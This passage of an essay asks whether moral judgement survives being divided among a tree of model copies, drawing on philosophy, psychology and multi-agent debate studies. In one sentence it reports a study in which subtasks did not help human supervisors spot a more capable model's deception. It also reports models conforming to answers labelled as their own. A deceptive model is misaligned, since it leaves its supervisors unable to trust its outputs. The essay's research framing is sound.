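Ought (2018) also started Relay, a project to see how people would divide work if they didn't have to use a tree of questions and answers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as an experiment in collaborative programming. Participants worked on puzzles like those of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. Each person had a few minutes before passing the work, with notes, to the next.

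One participant later recalled a puzzle that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Writing the test took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. His questioner pointed out that a single experiment is only a small data point.

The task of writing a test for prime numbers is easy to pass on because the test is right or wrong whatever the rest of the program does, so the next person can rely on it. A few parts of Helen's problem are like this, such as what an executor must legally disclose. But whether it would be cruel to tell Ben depends on Marta, on what Agnes has been through and on how Helen would put it.

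Errors can also accumulate over long chains, even when every piece is independent. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, tested an early model on nested arithmetic expressions. The model made more mistakes as the nesting grew deeper, and the researchers noted that the final answer is right only if every step is. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 14 steps is entirely right about half the time, and a chain of 50 about 8% of the time. A 500-word case would need 14 or 50 pieces under the two limits Christiano considered. A moral tree need not fail this way, because copies can check one another's work and today's models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. But checking helps more with slips than with a fact that no copy received.

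### Recent work on dividing supervision

Recent studies that divide tasks between people and much more capable models broadly repeat this pattern. In Xu and colleagues' study, subtasks helped people when each subtask had its own answer, but did not help them spot deception, which depends on how the parts of an exchange fit together. In both this study and a larger one by Shi and colleagues, the model did most of the work, so neither is a clean test of splitting.

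Yuan and colleagues' study of sub-agents offers the most useful approach to the problem because it measures how closely the steps of a task depend on one another. By that measure, a moral case is easy to divide if the significance of each fact is fairly independent of the others, and hard if any fact may cancel another. Some moral questions are probably easy to divide. Comparing how two bus routes affect different neighbourhoods might be one, unless the city may have broken a promise to one of those neighbourhoods.

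None of the experiments by Ought or EleutherAI used a moral case, but it would not be hard to run one that did. Researchers could write cases like Helen's, each with one detail that changes how the others count and doesn't belong to any obvious part. Some participants would read the whole case, others would work in a tree, and the researchers would count how often the final answer mentioned the detail. This test wouldn't need an agreed measure of success in ethics, because it is easy to check whether an answer mentions Marta even though people may disagree about what Helen should say to Ben.

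## Passing on in words what one person sees

Suppose one copy of Helen reads the whole file and sees at once that the accusation against Marta matters more than Agnes's embarrassment. The node above her has not read the file and has to act on her message, perhaps a few sentences long. Nodes in a tree share nothing but such messages, so it matters whether words can express what she saw, whether writing it down distorts her own view of it, and what the reader gains from the message.

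### Whether there are words for it

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, known for criticizing early AI research, thought that skilled people mostly act without using concepts or reasons. He and McDowell argued about this in the 2000s, partly over how to read Aristotle. *Two Forms of Deliberation* compares their positions.

They agree that a wise person perceives what a situation demands, and that general rules could not replace this perception. One of Dreyfus's favourite examples is a person who walks into a lift and, without thinking, stands at the right distance from everyone else. Children learn this by copying their parents and adjusting by trial and error, not by being taught rules about distances. Dreyfus thinks that much of ethical life is similar, as when somebody helps a blind person across the road. He thinks the responses of well-brought-up people fit each situation so closely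 that "they could not be captured in general concepts". In his view, reasons, deliberation and self-awareness play no part in such actions.

McDowell thinks a wise person's perception involves concepts throughout, so she acts for a reason even if she never stops to deliberate. In *Mind and World* (1994) he answered the objection that people can see more shades of colour than they have names for. Someone looking at a nameless shade can still think of it as "that shade". Similarly, someone who could not define what made a remark cruel might still say, "It was the way he paused before her name."

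Dreyfus draws a stronger conclusion than his evidence supports. He points out that an athlete who starts to think about how her hand is throwing the ball often throws worse, and he infers that reflection has no place in skilled action. *Two Forms of Deliberation* objects that reflection may interfere with some skilled actions and still be at work in others. Dreyfus also assumes that a concept must be something like a rule detached from the situation. But in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, Nagase (2026) reads McDowell as holding that an ability is conceptual if people can improve it by working out how the features of a situation bear on one another. They need not reflect every time they use it, or be able to state a general rule. A chess novice may spend a long time on the knight and the queen when the rook decides the position. If a teacher tells him to look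 at the rook, he learns something he can use in later games, even though the teacher has not given him a rule.

McDowell seems to have the better argument, at least about moral judgement. Aristotle required that people act knowingly and choose the action for its own sake, and it is hard to see how they could do that without any reasons. It would also be hard to hold someone responsible who had no reasons. The neonatal nurses Klein described also support McDowell's view, because careful questioning drew out cues that they could not name at first.

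This is of limited help to a tree. "That shade" only works while both people can see the colour, and "look at the rook" only works if the novice has the board in front of him. Chess players can send a whole position in one line of notation, so a copy in another room could look at the rook too, but there is no such notation for a family quarrel. If a helper writes that the cruelty was in the way he paused before her name, the top node learns that he paused and that the helper thought this cruel, but it can't hear the pause for itself. Dreyfus would presumably tell the helper to send a recording, and McDowell would have no reason to disagree. On McDowell's account, then, a message works well for directing attention to material that both nodes have, and much less well as a substitute for that material.

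### People who cannot give their reasons

If moral perception were as wordless as Dreyfus thought, we would expect people to hold moral verdicts they cannot justify. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed that they often do, and called this moral dumbfounding. In 2000 he, Bjorklund and Murphy interviewed 31 American students about a story in which an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students approved at first. The interviewer kept reminding them that it had harmed nobody, and many ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." By the end 32% approved, and the other 68% apparently held a verdict they could not support.

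Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but stopped giving them because of the interview. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These undergraduates found it quite believable that the pair would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

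The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. These 21 initially gave an average of two reasons each. After the interviewer insisted that nobody had been or would be harmed, they gave fewer than one reason for every three students, but none changed their verdict. Fifteen said they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed it would have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

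In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for genuine dumbfounding. They considered only students who believed that Julie and Mark had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Fourteen students qualified, and four of them had condemned the act. In interviews, one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, and two each changed an answer to remove the conflict. The fourth kept his verdict and could not defend it, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%.

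That figure makes the effect look rarer than the evidence supports. Most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, because they approved of the act or had a reason against it. Of the three who condemned it without a reason, one was dumbfounded, but three people are too few to estimate a percentage. The researchers also accept that people who see something as wrong quickly assume it is harmful, so some of the students may have found their reasons after reaching the verdict. All the samples were small groups of undergraduates. Still, the interviews are good evidence that silence under questioning is a poor sign that someone has no reasons.

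A top node that asks its helper "since no one was hurt, why do you object?" does roughly what the interviewer did to the students. The helper may drop a sound objection because the question seems to rule it out, and the top node will take the reply to mean that there was no objection. If Helen tends to give way when pressed, a copy of her would at least know that.

### When describing something makes it harder to recognise

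Even when people can describe what they saw, there is some evidence that doing so makes them worse at recognizing it later. In experiments that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a film of a robbery, and some of them then wrote a description of the robber's face. Those who did were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs afterwards. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

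According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with people writing the description straight after the film. Writing it lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original experiments. When the laboratories used the original timing, with a delay before the description, the effect was close to its original size. So the harm is real, but it seems to depend heavily on when people write. One possible explanation is that a description written from a fading memory is more likely to replace what is left of that memory. If so, a helper should write while the case is still in front of it, as nodes normally would.

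Researchers have looked for the same effect in language models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers use this kind of step-by-step reasoning because it improves results on many tasks, especially mathematics. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six kinds of task on which thinking in words makes people worse, and found that it also made models clearly worse on three of them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the three:

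- judging whether new strings of letters fit a hidden pattern, after seeing examples of it
- recognising a face among others that fit the same description
- learning labels that mostly follow a rule but have exceptions

The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, on the hidden patterns. That figure compares o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, with GPT-4o answering directly, so other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap. On the remaining three tasks, reasoning helped in some cases, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest.

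These studies didn't test moral perception, and the models they used are now two years old, but their tasks have moral counterparts. Two remarks can both fit the description "he teased her about her job", although one was affectionate and the other was meant to hurt. Someone who thinks aloud about labels with exceptions is likely to settle on the rule, because the rule is the part they can put into words.

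More recent results are mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found something similar on tests of whether models can work out what other people believe and want. Models did best with a moderate amount of deliberation, and long deliberation tended to accompany failure. Ambiguity in particular led them to search in many directions and change answers that were right. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extra reasoning helped models see what somebody meant in a social setting, because it let them reconsider a literal reading. It hurt them on some questions about physics and about the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes correct. These findings are compatible if a little reflection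 helps people and models get past a literal reading and a lot of it leads them to abandon a good one.

Reasoning in words may also remove mistaken impressions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats social stereotypes as hidden patterns that a learner picks up from examples. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the models' measured bias by up to 91% in some settings. Murdoch's mother-in-law would have benefited from that, since people often drop a reaction like her dislike of D's accent when they try to justify it. But she might also have dropped a sound reaction that she could not justify. A tree that acts only on what its nodes can put into words will lose some prejudices and some insights, and no study shows in what proportion.

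### Taking someone's word for it

A message could tell the top node what to do without helping it see why. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of moral testimony, which means accepting a moral judgement because somebody else makes it. Most people will take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but many are uneasy about taking anybody's word that something is morally wrong.

Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, because understanding involves being able to explain the judgement in her own words and work out what follows if the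 facts are a little different. She can't tell from her friend's verdict what to think about eating eggs, or a deer that has died in a road accident. Hills thinks that people have strong reasons to aim for understanding, because acting well includes acting for the reasons that make the action right, and because they should be able to justify themselves to others.

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues that moral testimony is no worse than any other kind. Sensible people ask for moral advice all the time. A manager who suspects that she is too fond of one of her staff does well to ask a colleague whether a warning would be fair, and to accept the answer. Sliwa attributes our unease about some cases to other things, such as what a person's need to ask reveals about him. If a man needs a friend to tell him that he should not humiliate his children, the fault was there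 before he asked, and it is good that he asked.

Hills and Sliwa seem to disagree less about what testimony can pass on than about how much its limits matter. In a tree, how much they matter depends on what the top node does with a helper's reply. If it only passes the reply on, it needs a correct verdict and good grounds for trusting it, as Sliwa describes. Usually, though, it has to combine the reply with others. Suppose a helper writes "Tell Ben about the loan", and the top node then hears from another helper that Ben has apologised to Marta and corrected what he told the neighbour. With only the verdict, the top node cannot tell whether the advice still stands. If the helper had written "Tell Ben about the loan, because he is blaming Marta for the missing money", the top node could tell that the main reason no longer held. It needs to be able to work out what follows when the facts change,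 which Eleanor could not do.

A defender of amplification has a strong reply. Eleanor needs more than a sentence from her friend because she has not thought about animals before, but a copy of Helen already has Helen's moral understanding and lacks only some facts. Nine extra words, "because he is blaming Marta for the missing money", are enough for the copy to see the point for herself. Copies of one person may be the best audience for a short moral explanation, because the writer can leave out everything they share.

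The reply is weaker when the helper can't put its reason into a sentence, as with the pause before the name. Then the top node has to take the helper's word. Sliwa gives good grounds for doing so when the other person is better placed to judge, and the helper was better placed to judge the remark, since it heard the pause. But it has no better character or more experience than the top node, so the top node has no reason to defer to it about how much the cruelty should count against everything else in the case. The top node would have to weigh the cruelty knowing only that a copy of itself had judged the remark cruel. One such judgement may do little damage, but a tree ten levels deep could accumulate a great many.

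### Writing down what to attend to

A message could describe what to look for, instead of giving a verdict or a reason. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) tried something like this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to record people's values in a form an AI system could use, and thought slogans ("be fair") and opinions about particular cases were both unsuitable. They recorded each value as a list of what a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where attending to those things is part of how the person wants to live and not only a means to some other goal.

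A language model interviewed each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult question, such as a woman's request for advice about an abortion. It asked about times when they had acted on what they cared about, and drafted a short card that the participant could check. A participant who had once been in the same position might end up with a card instructing the chatbot to look for signs that the woman is afraid of her family, and for moments when she talks about what she herself wants. Participants then read stories about a person who moved from living by one card to living by another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser than others in each kind of situation.

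They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final map was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often came out on top, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had told the participants who the experts were.

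These cards are closer to what McDowell and Murdoch had in mind than any code of conduct, because they direct a person's attention and leave the judgement open. The vote for people with experience is also encouraging if wisdom comes from experience, as Aristotle thought.

The study did not test whether the cards pass on a way of seeing. Its main results measure whether people felt well represented and fairly treated, and people can feel both about a card that would be useless to anybody else. To test the cards, researchers could give one to a stranger and check whether the stranger notices what its author would have noticed in a new case. They would also need to check what the card leaves out. A card can list fear and independence as things to notice, but its reader still has to recognise fear in a message that doesn't mention it, and decide what to do when a frightened woman asks to be told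 what to do. The map does not settle that either, because it ranks whole values for a kind of situation, not the features of one woman's life. A vote on what counts as wiser also does not protect anybody against a prejudice that most voters share. Murdoch's M, for example, would have found plenty of people in her circle who agreed that taste in clothes is a sign of character.

### Groups of copies that discuss a dilemma

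*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how moral judgements change when language models discuss them. The setup was close to the situation in a tree, because each group consisted of copies of one model. The study used six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. In one condition, a single copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral norm for the greater good. In the other, two or three copies discussed the same dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement, and then each gave a final rating in private.

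After discussion, the copies became more willing to cause harm for the greater good. Across all dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating rose by about a third. The shift came from what psychologists call personal dilemmas, in which somebody has to harm a person directly, such as by pushing one man to his death to save five people. In these, the odds rose by about 80%. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, in which somebody might only flip a switch, did not change significantly. The effect appeared in all six models, although for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three.

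Human groups also shift in this direction, and earlier research suggests that they do so because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the shift in models. Some models seemed to care less about norms, while GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when the benefit was large. The researchers also report that equal concern for strangers and friends rose on average, but this is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. It fell significantly in three models and rose significantly in none, while willingness to cause harm rose in five of the six. The shift seems better established than any of the explanations for it.

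The researchers found that how emotional or abstract the copies' arguments were, and how much they concentrated on harm, did not account for the shift. This counts against one explanation that would fit the difference between the two kinds of dilemma, that "five lives against one" wins the argument because it is easy to write in a message and the horror of pushing a man is not. The shift may also come from thinking for longer and not from hearing what others think, because the copies in groups had six rounds in which to reconsider and a single copy did not. Christiano would expect more thought to change people's minds, and a utilitarian would say that it changed them for the better. The experiment cannot show whether the utilitarian is right, but it does show that the verdict of a group of copies is not simply what one copy would have said.

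The order in which messages arrive can matter too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an internet forum, choosing those on which users had disagreed most. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's explanations, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two changed theirs in between 28% and 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

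A wise judge would hardly be stubborn or compliant depending on who speaks first. Still, the messages may have passed on reasons as well as verdicts. Another model labelled up to five values in each explanation. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two sides' values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% where they never agreed. Models that changed their verdict often took up values that their opponent had raised, such as personal autonomy. Hills would want to know whether they had come to understand the other side or had only learned what to write in support of a verdict they had accepted, and the overlap doesn't show which. The labels are also rough, since the labelling model and a human judge often chose different values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and all three models are now out of date.

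*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) studied what makes newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, change their answers to moral questions. It used 78 dilemmas, again with a seven-point scale, and measured how likely a model was to choose each answer before and after it received a message. It did not repeat the experiment of Keshmirian and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether current models shift in the same direction.

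In one experiment, they told a model that an answer it had not favoured was its own earlier answer, the user's, or another AI's. The table gives the share of cases in which three of the older models then preferred the planted answer to their real one.

| Model | "Your" earlier answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
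| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The content was the same each time, and most of the difference came from the word "your". This is a problem for a tree of copies, where every message comes from a version of the reader. If nodes trust a reply because it is their own, they will accept a copy's mistake more readily than a stranger's. Newer models are much less prone to this. The gap between an answer attributed to the model itself and one attributed to another AI was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, though it was still 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

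Distance from the reader's own view also mattered. When a message argued for an answer one or two steps away on the scale, the models typically closed 30–50% of the gap. When the answer was four or more steps away, they closed only 7–24%, and differences in argument quality did not explain this. The pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions, though the study included only 17. Being slow to accept distant views protects a node against bad advice, but a copy that has seen something the others missed is likely to hold a view far from theirs. If one copy of M came to see D as spontaneous, the others would find its note the hardest to accept.

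Wang and Koch also put a model in a group with three other copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. Two less capable models lost confidence steadily as more of the copies disagreed with them. Five more capable models held their position against a majority as long as one copy agreed with them, and three of the five were most confident in that situation. When all three copies disagreed, the more capable models gave up their original answer in 41.5% of cases and the less capable ones in 91.5%. The researchers warn that the more capable models in their sample also tend to be newer, and that two models are too few to represent the weaker group.

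Christiano's original tree avoids some of these pressures, because the helpers do not see one another's replies and only the node above reads them all. If one of four copies of Helen thinks the accusation against Marta is what matters, the others cannot talk her out of it before she answers. But the Helen at the top then reads three replies that agree and one that does not, all from copies of herself, and the dissenting reply is the furthest from what she expected.
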